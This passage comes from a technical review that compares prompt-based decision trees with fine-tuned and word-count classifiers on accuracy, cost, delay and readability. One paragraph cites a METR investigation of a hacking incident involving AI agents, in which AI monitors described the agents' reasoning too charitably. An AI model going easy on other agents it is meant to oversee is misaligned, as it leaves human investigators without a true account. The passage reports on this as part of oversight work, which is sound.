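3. The model reviews each finished path. If it is more than 70% confident that the leaf has the wrong label, the program changes the label.

With two labelled examples per class, these trees averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight datasets, compared with 63.7% for CART. Two earlier methods, which have a model draft the whole tree from its knowledge alone, averaged 62.6% and 56.4% in the same tests, so even a few labelled examples matter.

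The method's lead over CART shrinks as the number of examples grows. On Nursery, a dataset about applications to nursery schools, the method scored 76.2% with six examples, while CART scored 60.2%. With 48 examples, the method scored 84.0%, CART 80.1%, and plain logistic regression 85.5%. Letting the model overrule leaf labels raised accuracy by 8% on a diabetes dataset, but a leaf may then contradict the examples that reached it. Qiu and colleagues tested the method only on tables, where a rule can refer to a named column.

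### Choosing between code and prompts

One reason to use code is cost. CLIPPER's learning runs cost about $0.04 each with a small model, and the finished rules classify without any model calls. They also always give the same output for the same input, even if a provider changes its model. Learning the rules again may produce different ones, though, and repeated runs of RuleChef, a method with the same aim, varied by about three points of F1.

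*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) has a model write regular expressions, tests them on held-out examples and prompts the model to repair the failures. The program accepts a repair only if the held-out F1 doesn't fall or the precision improves. It also records how often each rule is right, so weak rules are easy to find. When the task was to mark personal information in court decisions, a rule for dates was right in 95% of its 362 matches, while a rule for people's initials was right in 35% of its 17 matches.

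A person can then correct a single rule. For example, the rule for quantities had been matching case numbers such as "1432/03". One sentence of feedback on this rule, given with comments on two others, raised the F1 for quantities from 5.7 to 35.6 after two model calls. A prompt node can also be tested on labelled examples, but rewording its question has less predictable effects than changing a pattern.

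People sometimes also have reason to distrust a model's judgement of the material. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident involving AI agents. The investigators used AI to help write simple patterns for sorting the agents' messages. They preferred this to having models label the messages directly, because models tended to describe the agents' reasoning too charitably.

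The reason to use prompts is that a model can judge a text by its meaning. In "Lovely costumes. I still wanted my two hours back.", a pattern can find "lovely", but no practical list of patterns covers all the ways to say that a film wasted someone's time. CLIPPER's results are consistent with this. Its error was 2% on text-message spam, which often contains telltale words and numbers, and about 25% on sentences from IMDb. In ACT's tests, small models with a single prompt misclassified only about 5% of IMDb reviews, though the texts were different from CLIPPER's.

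Kovács and colleagues compared prompting the model Kimi-K2 directly with having it write rules as code. They tried both methods on the same 200 questions from bank customers about five subjects, such as exchange rates or the arrival of a card.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| RuleChef, 126 rules | 97.6 | 61.0 | 75.1 |

When the rules gave an answer, they were right about as often as the model, but 37.5% of the questions matched no rule. Better rules can close much of this gap. CLIPPER, which used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to write the rules, trained on 200 other questions and had an error of 8.0% on what appear to be the same 200 questions. That is about 16 mistakes, compared with 4 for the prompted model.

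For the court decisions, the rules did better than prompting on dates, quantities and codes, which have a regular form, while prompting did better overall on people, organisations, places and other categories that depend on meaning. The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per document and the prompted model took about 1,500.

The RuleChef and CLIPPER comparisons use a single prompt rather than a tree of prompts, so they can't show how much more accurate a tree would be than code, or whether the gain would justify the model calls.

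A user can combine approaches by using different ones for different texts. RuleChef can learn from the answers of a model already in use and take over the questions that its rules cover. After observing 50 answers, it had 40 rules that covered half of the bank questions with a precision of 96%, and the model handled the other half. Singh and colleagues tried a similar division with Aug-GAM, a classifier that adds up a fixed score for each phrase. Aug-GAM handled the half of the texts on which it was most confident, and a fine-tuned neural network handled the rest. Average accuracy was only about half a point lower than with the network alone.

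## Accuracy and cost compared with fine-tuning and simpler classifiers

Morris and colleagues describe tree prompting as competitive with fine-tuning. Their evidence comes from GPT-2 Large, the only model for which they list scores for both methods. They ran the trees themselves but copied the fine-tuned scores from *kNN Prompting* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

### Tree prompting and a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large

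The two papers have ten tasks in common. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Labels | Fine-tuned | Single tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 90.7 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| SUBJ | 2 | 86.1 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| MPQA | 2 | 87.6 | 85.2 | 85.5 |
| CR | 2 | 86.7 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| MR | 2 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| RTE | 2 | 55.4 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| CB | 3 | 70.0 | 58.9 | 63.7 |
| AG News | 4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 83.2 |
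| TREC | 6 | 71.2 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 96.5 | 91.0 | 94.7 |
| Average | | 81.9 | 79.3 | 81.2 |

A single tree beats the fine-tuned model on three tasks and trails it by 2.6 points on average. Only the ensemble achieves the five wins in ten tasks that Morris and colleagues report for tree prompting, and it makes 35.7 model calls per text, compared with 7.8 for the single tree. One of the five wins is on RTE, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. The ensemble's 0.2-point lead there is not meaningful because all three methods score close to chance.

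Xu and colleagues never tested the emotion tweets dataset, so the published table's eleventh comparison, 81.9% for the fine-tuned model against 46.4% for the tree, isn't real. Their fine-tuned GPT-2 Large averaged 81.88% over the ten tasks above, and Morris and colleagues evidently copied this average into the wrong column. The same thing happened to the average for BERT, a small language model from 2018. Including the false entry lowers the tree's average to 76.3% and more than doubles fine-tuning's lead.

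A second problem makes the trees look better than they should. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on 128 examples per label, or 256 in total for SST2. Morris and colleagues presumably fitted the trees to the full training sets, which would be more than 260 times as much data for SST2. CB is the exception because it has only 250 training examples, so neither method could have had more. The fine-tuned model has its largest lead there, at 11 points.

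A fairer test would use the full training sets for fine-tuning too. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, did this with BERT on four of the datasets. The next table compares those results with the others.

| Task | BERT, 128 per label | BERT, full data | Tree, GPT-2 Large | Tree, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 88.3 | 94.5 | 91.5 | 93.6 |
| AG News | 88.0 | 94.4 | 80.9 | 88.5 |
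| DBPedia | 95.1 | 99.4 | 91.0 | 98.6 |
| IMDB | – | 93.4 | 90.1 | 93.8 |

Training on the full data raises BERT's scores by four to six points, which puts it ahead of a tree that uses the much larger Llama 2 on three of the four tasks. The comparison is rough because the test texts differ. On SST2 it probably favours BERT, because Valdes Gonzalez split the original training set at random. That set contains many fragments of the same sentences, so some test fragments probably overlap with training fragments.

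A larger answering model can make up for the lack of fine-tuning. With GPT-J, a single tree averages 84.9% on the ten shared tasks, three points more than the fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. But GPT-J has almost eight times as many parameters, and the tree calls it an average of 8.9 times per text, so each prediction takes roughly 70 times as much computation, not counting the solved examples in the prompts. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that kNN prompting overtook fine-tuned BERT only once the answering model had six billion parameters. They expect fine-tuning the large model itself to do better still, given enough computing power.

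GPT-3 was far larger than any of the models in the trees, and in 2023 most people could use it only through OpenAI's paid service. An ensemble of trees on GPT-2 Small averaged 78.9% on four tasks, while GPT-3 averaged 72.1% with a plain instruction and 75.9% with an automatically generated prompt. Most of the difference comes from FPB, a set of sentences from financial news, where GPT-3 scored 39.6% with the plain instruction and 57.2% with the generated prompt. With the better of the two prompts on each task, GPT-3 averaged 79.3% and lost to the GPT-2 Small ensemble only on FPB. The GPT-J ensemble averaged 89.9% and beat GPT-3 on all four tasks.

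This result is now mainly of historical interest. The GPT-J ensemble scored 94.5% on IMDB after learning from labelled reviews. GPT-4o, itself now an old model, scored 96.1% in Valdes Gonzalez's tests with one instruction and no labelled reviews.

### ACT, fine-tuned models and word counts

Grari and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they ran all the methods themselves on the same small datasets. Besides BERT and RoBERTa, they tested three classifiers without language pretraining, which use only word counts weighted by TF-IDF. This weighting gives a word a high value if it is frequent in one text but rare in the others. The three classifiers are an ordinary CART tree; RuleFit, which adds up weighted if-then rules; and XGBoost, which combines up to 200 boosted trees. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with ACT at its best setting for each task.

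| Task | ACT, average of four models | ACT, GPT-4.1 Mini | BERT | RoBERTa | Word-count tree | RuleFit | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 72.8 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 89.8 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 83.0 |
| Spam | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| Jailbreaks | 93.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 92.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Bank customers | 65.2 | 68.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 56.7 |
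| IMDB | 95.1 | 96.3 | 90.2 | 92.7 | 66.8 | 75.2 | 76.2 |
| Average | 85.1 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 90.7 | 78.9 | 82.4 | 81.8 |

Both fine-tuned models beat ACT's four-model average on every task except IMDB. Their lead is at most three emails in 600 on spam but about 17 points on tuberculosis. GPT-4.1 Mini, the strongest of ACT's four models, closes much of the gap. It ties with BERT on spam and comes within two texts of RoBERTa on jailbreaks, but trails by eight points on tuberculosis and almost four on the bank task.

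Grari and colleagues call ACT competitive with these models, which is fair for spam and jailbreaks but not for tuberculosis. They did not fine-tune Gemma or Qwen, the two open models used to answer ACT's questions. Both are much larger than BERT, so the table may understate what fine-tuning can do.

ACT beats both fine-tuned models only on IMDB, and a tree isn't necessary there because DSPy's single prompt did just as well.

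ACT's lead over the word-count methods also comes from IMDB. On the other four tasks, RuleFit averages 84.3%, XGBoost 83.2% and ACT 82.6%. Word counts fail on film reviews because people praise and condemn films in much the same words. They work well on the tuberculosis descriptions, which reuse stock phrases. For example, the two patients quoted in the paper both describe heavy pain in the left temple. A three-level tree that tests for words such as "nasal" classified 78.8% of the patients correctly, six points more than ACT's average on this task.

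ACT still trailed the best word-count tree when both were trained on the full set of 1,994 patients. The tree scored 85.5%, while ACT scored 73.7% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 81.4% with GPT-4.1 Mini. Always predicting an allergy would score 66.5%, since about two thirds of these patients have one.

BERT's score of 90.3% shows that the descriptions contain a lot of information that ACT's questions missed. The scores alone don't show how much of this information is medical, such as combinations of symptoms that no single question covers, and how much comes from quirks in how the descriptions were written, which would be useless for real patients.

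For the bank data, Grari and colleagues report no result for an obvious baseline, an ordinary decision tree that uses the columns of the original table. Word counts handle the written customer profiles badly because they treat the ages 41 and 42 as two unrelated words.

*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* does not compare LSPs with a fine-tuned model. A trivial classifier would probably beat LSPs on the paper's symbolic tasks. For DT-Hard, a table that stores the label of each of the eight inputs would always be correct. The bird descriptions would be a more informative test, since a fine-tuned BERT could show whether the LSPs scored low because of the descriptions or the rules.

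### Stronger answering models

Grari and colleagues also ran ACT on three GPT-4.1 models of increasing size. The table compares the accuracy of trees of depth three, with 20 rounds per node, to that of a single prompt that asks the model to reason step by step. The costs are for training on the tuberculosis task.

| | GPT-4.1 Nano | GPT-4.1 Mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis, single prompt | 63.3 | 61.2 | 62.2 |
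| Tuberculosis, ACT | 67.2 | 76.2 | 81.8 |
| Bank customers, single prompt | 48.5 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Bank customers, ACT | 67.0 | 69.2 | 72.5 |
| Cost of training ACT | $2.02 | $5.58 | $36.11 |

The larger models were no better than the smallest one at diagnosing these patients from general knowledge. But ACT still gained almost 15 points, so the larger models must have written better questions, answered them more accurately, or both. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because the same model wrote and answered the questions. The distinction matters for cost because a user could use a strong model to write the questions once and a cheap one to answer them. LSPs on pictures gained 11 points when only the learner model changed, which suggests that better questions account for at least part of ACT's gain.

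With GPT-4.1, ACT overtakes the word-count tree on tuberculosis and matches RoBERTa on the bank task, but it is still 8.5 points behind BERT on tuberculosis. Adding a level to the tree may be a cheaper way to improve it than using a stronger model. With one more level, GPT-4.1 Mini reached 82.3% on tuberculosis, slightly more than GPT-4.1 did without the extra level. Judging by how much that level raised token use for GPT-4.1 Nano, training the Mini tree would cost about $8, compared with $36 for the GPT-4.1 tree. Grari and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4.1, so it is unknown whether current models would close the remaining gap.

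### When fine-tuning wins

The amount of labelled data matters most. With ten labelled restaurant reviews, Schick and Schütze's fine-tuned model was no better than guessing, so a prompt is the better choice at that scale. With 128 examples per label, fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than tree prompting on the same model. Fine-tuning also beat ACT on three of the four tasks that each had 600 examples in total. Trees also need enough data to avoid overfitting, so only a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes is large enough for a good tree but too small to fine-tune BERT.

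The second consideration is whether the answering model can already do the task. On IMDB, RoBERTa scored 92.7% with 600 training reviews in Grari and colleagues' tests and 94.8% with 25,000 in Valdes Gonzalez's, both below GPT-4o's score with no training reviews. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) also reports that large models without labelled examples often match or beat fine-tuned BERT-like models, on tasks that include classifying sentiment in parliamentary speeches and the topics of news articles. The comparison used publicly available fine-tuned models, as many people would in practice, but models trained on texts from the same source as the test might have scored higher.

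Valdes Gonzalez compared fine-tuning with prompting when such training data is plentiful. He fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT, and prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without solved examples. The table gives the best F1 for each approach and the range of costs in dollars per million texts.

| Task | Labels | Fine-tuned, F1 | Prompted, F1 | Fine-tuned, cost | Prompted, cost |
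|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 12–33 | 843–2,120 |
| SST2 | 2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 5–8 | 192–600 |
| AG News | 4 | 94.6 | 91.4 | 6–10 | 276–1,272 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 7–11 | 463–2,702 |

The AG News result is the most relevant to trees. Sport is easy to tell from business, but an article about a software company's profits could be business or technology, and the right label depends on the dataset's convention. A fine-tuned model learns this convention from 120,000 examples. A prompt that only names the four topics can't convey it, so a more capable model would have the same problem. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt lowered Claude's F1 by 0.8 points.

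A tree can learn some of these conventions because its questions and leaf labels are chosen using the training data. So trees on current models are most promising for tasks like AG News, the tuberculosis descriptions and the bank customers, which are also the tasks where fine-tuning does best. On tasks like IMDB, newer models don't need labelled data, so a tree can improve the results very little.

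More labels tend to favour fine-tuning too. In the comparison on GPT-2 Large, the single tree trails by an average of 1.2 points on the six two-label tasks and by 4.6 points on the four with more labels. Part of the wider gap may come from the training data, since 128 examples per label makes a larger training set when there are more labels. The tree's structure is also a disadvantage, because a fine-tuned model scores all 14 DBPedia labels in one pass, while a tree of yes/no questions needs at least four levels to have a leaf for each. ACT would need a separate tree for each label, which would take about 40 calls per text if each path had three questions.

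Learning a tree and fine-tuning a new model both require labelled examples. *BTZSC* (2026) compares methods that don't, using 22 datasets. The best rerankers, models that score how well a text matches a query, did better than language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and cost substantially less to run. This may matter for trees too, because each question in ACT is a small classification task, and Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B are in that size range. A reranker might answer "Is there evidence of coughing up blood?" as well as these models for less money, but Grari and colleagues didn't try one.

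### Training costs

Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute once the labels exist. In Valdes Gonzalez's experiments, the models typically reached their best validation score within a single pass over the training data, on one graphics processor. Training a word-count tree doesn't require a graphics processor.

Training ACT on 600 texts cost between $1 and $36, depending on the model and settings, and the cost rises with the number of texts. Running the pool of prompts in tree prompting is much more expensive on large datasets. At the price Valdes Gonzalez paid for GPT-4o prompts with solved examples, the 2.7 million calls for SST2 would cost about $1,040. Kumar and colleagues avoid this expense by learning rules as code, which costs about $0.04 per run.

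All of these methods except plain prompting need labels. If people have to supply them, 600 labels would cost more than training any of the ACT trees in the table above, even at ten cents each. Labeling may therefore be the largest expense, and using a tree does little to reduce it.

### Cost and delay per prediction

A fine-tuned model runs once per text, and a word-count tree makes no model calls. ACT's trees use fewer questions per case than their depth suggests. With the best settings, the average ranges from 1.14 questions per email on spam to 3.06 per patient on tuberculosis. On spam, the first question is therefore enough to classify most emails, so the tree is close to a single well-chosen prompt.

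On IMDB, each review takes an average of 2.28 questions. At the January 2026 prices that Valdes Gonzalez used, a million reviews would cost about $1,900 with GPT-4o, compared with $33 for RoBERTa. The RoBERTa figure is a low estimate, because it covers only the time the server spends on requests. ACT's training bill with GPT-4.1 Nano works out at about $0.20 per million tokens, so the same number of questions would cost roughly $150 with that smaller model. For a few thousand texts, even the GPT-4o tree would cost only a few dollars, so the difference hardly matters.

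Valdes Gonzalez combines accuracy, cost and delay in one score:

U = (F1 / cost) × exp(−delay / τ)

The delay is the median response time, and τ (500 milliseconds by default) sets how heavily the formula penalizes slow responses. Because the formula divides by cost, the score depends almost entirely on price. A program that labelled reviews at random would have an F1 of about 50 on IMDB and cost almost nothing, so it would get the highest score.

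The cost of avoiding one mistake is a more useful measure. On IMDB, prompting GPT-4o costs about $810 more per million reviews than RoBERTa and makes about 12,700 fewer mistakes, so each avoided mistake costs roughly six cents, which many businesses would pay. On AG News, prompting costs more and makes more mistakes. A tree on IMDB would cost more than twice as much as the single prompt, and there is no evidence that it would be more accurate, but people could read the path it took to each classification.

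Trees are slower because each question depends on the previous answer, so the calls must run one after another. GPT-4o's median response time on IMDB was 0.34 seconds, and Claude's was 1.31. At 2.28 questions per review, a tree would take about 0.8 seconds with GPT-4o and 3 seconds with Claude. RoBERTa took 0.62 seconds on an ordinary processor, and DistilBERT took 0.23. On the shorter SST2 and AG News texts, all three fine-tuned models responded within 0.2 seconds.

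Occasional slow responses also add up. If 5% of calls are unusually slow, about 14% of three-question paths will include at least one slow call. An ensemble with a fixed list of prompts is less affected because it can run them all at once. The single trees of Morris and colleagues, which make six to nine calls in sequence, could therefore take longer to answer than an ensemble of 40 prompts.

Using the expensive method only on hard cases can limit both cost and delay. *Best of Both Worlds* (2026) describes a system that sorts written survey responses by topic. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-based model labels every response, and GPT-3.5 takes over when the smaller model's confidence is below 0.5. The combination had an F1 of 97.5% and cost 4.4% as much as sending everything to GPT-3.5.

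When a fine-tuned model decides the large majority of cases alone and sends the uncertain ones to GPT-3.5, a tree of prompts could replace GPT-3.5 at little extra cost. People could then read the steps behind each decision on an uncertain case, but not behind the fine-tuned model's decisions.

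## Whether people can follow and check a tree of prompts

A tree of prompts is often less accurate than a fine-tuned model and costs more to run, so the main argument for using one is that people can read it. A reader might want to apply the tree to a new text by hand, find out what would have changed a decision, or spot a faulty question. The papers that introduce these trees contain very little evidence about whether people can do these things.

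### A test with human raters

*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* reports the most direct test. Wang and colleagues gave people with no background in machine learning some Palworld pictures and a drawing of a learned program, and asked them to label the pictures by following the program. The program was either an LSP, with rules written by GPT-4V, or a ProtoTree, with a patch of a training picture at each node. On average, people labelled 90.36% of the pictures correctly with the LSPs and 72.74% with the ProtoTrees. The table also gives the programs' own accuracy, in per cent.

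| Task | Labels | People using the LSP | LSP itself | People using the ProtoTree | ProtoTree itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-1 | 3 | 100 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Fire-2 | 5 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 50.0 | 62.7 |
| Dragon-1 | 3 | 100 | 90.0 | 100 | 98.3 |
| Dragon-2 | 4 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Electric-1 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Electric-2 | 4 | 100 | 98.0 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| Water-1 | 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 37.5 | 61.7 |

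On average, people came within about five points of the LSPs' own accuracy but fell almost 12 points short of the ProtoTrees'.

The paper doesn't give the number of raters, but the standard deviations suggest there were very few. On Fire-2, the LSP score is 70 with a deviation of 10, which two raters scoring 60 and 80 would produce. On Water-1, it is 75 with a deviation of 25, which fits scores of 50 and 100. Every entry is consistent with two raters who labelled three to five pictures per task. If that is right, the LSP raters made 6 mistakes in about 54 answers and the ProtoTree raters made 16. Larger numbers would also fit, but the exact averages deserve little weight.

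The study also had no group that received a single optimised prompt, which is the most important comparison here, so it can't show that branches make rules easier to follow. Both programs were trees, and they differed mainly in that the LSP used words and the ProtoTree used patches of pictures. They also differed in size. The ProtoTree printed in the paper has 31 nodes for four water creatures, and one branch contains seven nodes whose eight leaves all name the same creature. An LSP has at most four rules.

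The raters' scores measure correct labels, which isn't quite the same as following the program. A rater who misread a rule but recognised the creature would still get credit. The paper doesn't report results for a group that worked from the pictures alone, which would have shown how well people do without the program.

### Question length and medical symptoms

Grari and colleagues report no test of ACT with people. They count the characters in each question and the questions used per text. The ranges below cover the settings for depth and rounds, and each figure is an average over four models.

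| Task | Characters per question | Questions per text |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 78–93 | 2.4–3.1 |
| Spam | 94–143 | 1.1–1.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 136–155 | 2.0–2.6 |
| Bank customers | 82–91 | 2.9–3.1 |
| IMDB | 81–96 | 2.0–2.3 |

At the best settings, the questions on an average path total about 140 characters for spam and 390 for jailbreaks, compared with 87 for the generic question that ACT starts from. A full tuberculosis tree of depth four would have 15 questions and about 1,200 characters, which fits easily on a page.

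There isn't much to read, partly because Grari and colleagues capped the tree depth and told the model to keep questions simple. But a short question can still be unclear. For example, two readers could easily answer "Is the tone suspicious?" differently.

A short path can make a decision harder to examine. Grari and colleagues note that the tasks with longer questions tend to have shorter paths, because one question can combine several features. If the model answers "yes" to "coughing blood, weight loss, or high fever" for a patient, the answer doesn't record which symptom it found. Three separate questions would make the path longer but show exactly which finding to dispute.

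Their other measure compares the symptoms in ACT's tuberculosis questions with those listed by the World Health Organization, the British National Health Service and a review of research on diagnosis.

- **In both:** coughing up blood, fever, weight loss, swollen lymph nodes and fatigue.
- **Only in ACT:** shortness of breath and severe pain.
- **Only in the medical sources:** chest pain, headache, increased sweating and loss of appetite.

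Five of ACT's seven symptoms therefore have medical support, and ACT found five of the nine symptoms listed in the medical sources. Grari and colleagues suggest that some symptoms, such as loss of appetite, may be missing from the data, but both patients quoted in the paper mention loss of appetite. That symptom may not help to tell tuberculosis from an allergy in these descriptions.

The overlap is some evidence that a doctor would find the questions sensible. It is weaker evidence that ACT derived them from the data, because the model already contained information about tuberculosis. The overlap also concerns only which symptoms appear in the questions, and a tree could include the right symptoms but combine them badly.

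Sensible questions don't guarantee accurate answers either, since the word-count tree did better than ACT's average on this task. Word-count trees test for single words, including "our" and "any" in the spam tree. A person could apply those tests but couldn't judge whether they make sense. ACT's medically plausible questions may instead lead a reader to trust a tree that is wrong about more than a quarter of the patients.

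### Experiments with ordinary decision trees

Researchers have studied in more detail how people read ordinary decision trees. For *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues tested 69 people, mostly students and researchers in computing, on trees that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. The 11 main trees had between 3 and 11 leaves. The test included four kinds of task with right and wrong answers.

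| Task | What people had to do | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class that the tree gives to an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Work out which properties would have to change for the animal to get a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Decide whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Find the unusual property of a few animals in a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

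The first task is close to what Lipton called simulatability, and people did it almost perfectly. The second resembles contesting a decision. The fourth is closest to an audit, because the reader has to search the tree for something unexpected. People got more than a quarter of the answers wrong on this task. Data mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%.

People would probably do worse with a tree of prompts. In the survey, a table listed every property of the animal, so nobody had to judge whether it had feathers. At a prompt node, the reader has to interpret a text before choosing a branch. Most participants also knew more about decision trees than a typical patient or bank customer.

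How long people took on a question and how difficult they found it depended most on the depth of the leaf they needed. In the classification task, deeper leaves slowed people down without causing more mistakes. The total number of leaves mattered more for tasks that required reading most of the tree. This suggests that a short path is enough to make one decision easy to follow, but an auditor also needs the whole tree to be small. ACT's trees have at most 8 leaves at depth three and 16 at depth four, so the larger ones can have more leaves than any tree in the survey. The trees of Morris and colleagues use an average of six to nine questions per text, which is about as many as on the longest path in the survey, or more.

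Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to rate the 11 trees and looked for formulas that match the ratings. One of the best was

c = Σ (nₗ / n) × Bₗ

where nₗ is the number of examples that reach leaf l, n is the total number of examples, and Bₗ adds up the number of branches at each node on the path to that leaf. It had a correlation of 0.94 with the difficulty ratings. In a tree of yes/no questions, every node has two branches, so Bₗ is twice the length of the path and c is twice the average path length. This gives ACT's count of questions per text some support as a measure of readability. But the plain number of leaves did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.97, and 11 trees are too few to separate the two measures.

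People took longer and made more mistakes when they had to check a negative statement, and this mattered more than extra depth or leaves. Few of ACT's questions are about whether something is absent, which probably also helps readers.

A tree may not be the best way to display the rules. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees and two kinds of written rules. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables, and preferred them. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. Piltaver and colleagues also describe a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in which 50 students compared pairs of classifiers and found trees easier to understand than rules.

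The film tree from the first example would look like this as a table:

| Praises anything about the film? | Complaint outweighs the praise? | Recommends the film? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | – | negative |
| yes | no | – | positive |
| no | – | yes | positive |
| no | – | no | negative |

This display adds no model calls, because the program could still ask the questions one at a time. But it works well only for small trees of prompts. An ordinary tree often tests the same few properties in different places, which keeps the table narrow. ACT writes a new question for every node, so a full tree of depth four could need 15 columns, with 11 of them blank in every row.

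### Variants that are hard to read

Some design choices remove most of the benefit of using a tree. If the nodes are few-shot prompts, for example, the reader has to guess the rule at each node from its examples. Morris and colleagues concede that if the prompts are hard to interpret, the whole tree probably is too.

They make a similar concession about nearest-neighbour features, which are also difficult to check by hand. A reader would need the stored texts, the model's output probabilities for each, and the divergence between those probabilities and the new text's. Even then, the nearest text may be about a completely different subject.

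Boosted ensembles are even harder to follow and check. In a single tree, each leaf holds a label, so one path explains the decision. In the ensembles of Morris and colleagues, each leaf holds a number, and the program multiplies the numbers from 100 trees by 0.1 and adds them up. Each tree has up to three levels, so an ensemble can have 700 nodes. A person could read each question but would have to follow 100 paths to reproduce one label, and changing a single answer might not shift the total enough to change that label.

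The most accurate version in Morris and colleagues' main experiments is a boosted ensemble of few-shot prompts on Llama 2, which averages 85.9%. The most readable is a single tree with written questions. They don't compare the two on the same datasets, but other results suggest that choosing the readable version would lose little accuracy. Boosting adds only 1.1 to 1.7 points to a single tree's average accuracy, depending on the model. Replacing solved examples with written instructions improved the trees on GPT-2 Small, although such an old model may have been unusually bad at learning from examples.

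A tree of written questions can still be hard to understand. In the tree with six questions about praise, each question is clear and a reader can follow the path, but it is hard to see why praise for the storytelling should lead to one branch and praise for the dialogue to another.

### Reading a single prompt instead

A single prompt is also readable, and a short one is easier to understand than any tree. On a task like IMDB, where one prompt does about as well as ACT, the tree only adds questions to read.

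A prompt can also state some rules more naturally than a tree can. Suppose a bank's customers tend to leave if they are old and inactive, or if they are new and have complained. A prompt can say this in one sentence, but a tree that starts with age has to ask about new customers and complaints twice, once for people who aren't old and again for people who are old but active. ACT would learn the wording separately in each place, so a reader might not notice that the questions are meant to test the same thing.

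The advantage shrinks as a prompt gets longer, as with the optimised prompt that Agrawal and colleagues print. DSPy's prompts are hard to read for the same reason that few-shot nodes are. But short prompts may leave out part of the rule. Wang and colleagues found that the prompt optimisers often produced fairly simple prompts, which were less accurate than LSPs.

A tree's main advantage is that the questions and answers along a text's path show exactly how it reached its label, because the program chooses each branch from the model's answer. They don't show whether each answer follows from its question. With a single prompt, the model can be told to name the rule it used, but nothing in the program forces the label to depend on that rule.

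It is still an open question whether people understand a tree of prompts or a single prompt better. A fair test would write the same distinctions in both formats, give each version to a separate group, and set both groups tasks like those of Piltaver and colleagues. One task should be to find a faulty rule, since a tree ought to help most with that.

### Repairing a faulty question

An invented example shows how an audit could work. Suppose question 1 of the film tree is "Does the reviewer praise anything?", without the words "about the film". An auditor runs the tree on 200 new reviews, half of them positive, and counts the reviews at each leaf. The last column shows the counts after the repair.

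| Path | Label | Positive / negative, before | Positive / negative, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 2 yes | negative | 4 / 20 | 4 / 16 |
| 1 yes, 2 no | positive | 86 / 20 | 84 / 8 |
| 1 no, 3 yes | positive | 7 / 3 | 8 / 6 |
| 1 no, 3 no | negative | 3 / 57 | 4 / 70 |

The tree labels 170 reviews correctly before the repair. Of its 30 mistakes, 20 are negative reviews at the second leaf, so the auditor reads those first. Twelve of them praise something other than the film. One reads, "The novel is a masterpiece. Read it again instead." The model answers "yes" to question 1 because of the novel and "no" to question 2 because the review contains hardly any explicit complaint, so the tree labels it "positive".

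The auditor adds "about the film" to question 1 and runs it again on all 200 reviews. The answer changes from "yes" to "no" for 18 of them, including the 12 that revealed the problem. The other six are four negative reviews that question 2 had sorted correctly and two positive reviews. All 18 now go to question 3, which asks whether the reviewer recommends the film to anyone, and 14 of them get the right label, up from 6. The number of correctly labelled reviews rises from 170 to 178, and the weighted impurity of the split at the root falls from 0.363 to 0.292.

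The repair also affects the nodes below. Question 2 now receives a cleaner group, and the share of positive reviews at its "no" leaf rises from 81% to 91%. Question 3 becomes harder to answer. The model mistakes "Read it again instead" and two similar remarks for recommendations of the film, so the question's "yes" leaf is now only 8 to 6 in favour of "positive". Three more such errors would reverse the majority. The auditor should therefore reword question 3 as well, then run the training reviews through the repaired tree to recalculate the leaf labels.

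The other 182 reviews keep the same path and label, provided the model answers consistently. If the fault had been in question 2, the auditor would have needed to rerun only the 130 reviews that reached it. Adding the same words to a single prompt used in place of the tree could change any of the 200 labels, and there would be no intermediate answers to show why. Boosted ensembles lose this advantage because their trees share a small pool of prompts, so a change to one prompt can affect many trees.

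The auditor chose the new wording after reading the mistakes in these 200 reviews, so she still needs fresh reviews to confirm the gain. The experts who edited GPTree improved its results on the founders they worked with, but not on new founders.

### Disputing one decision

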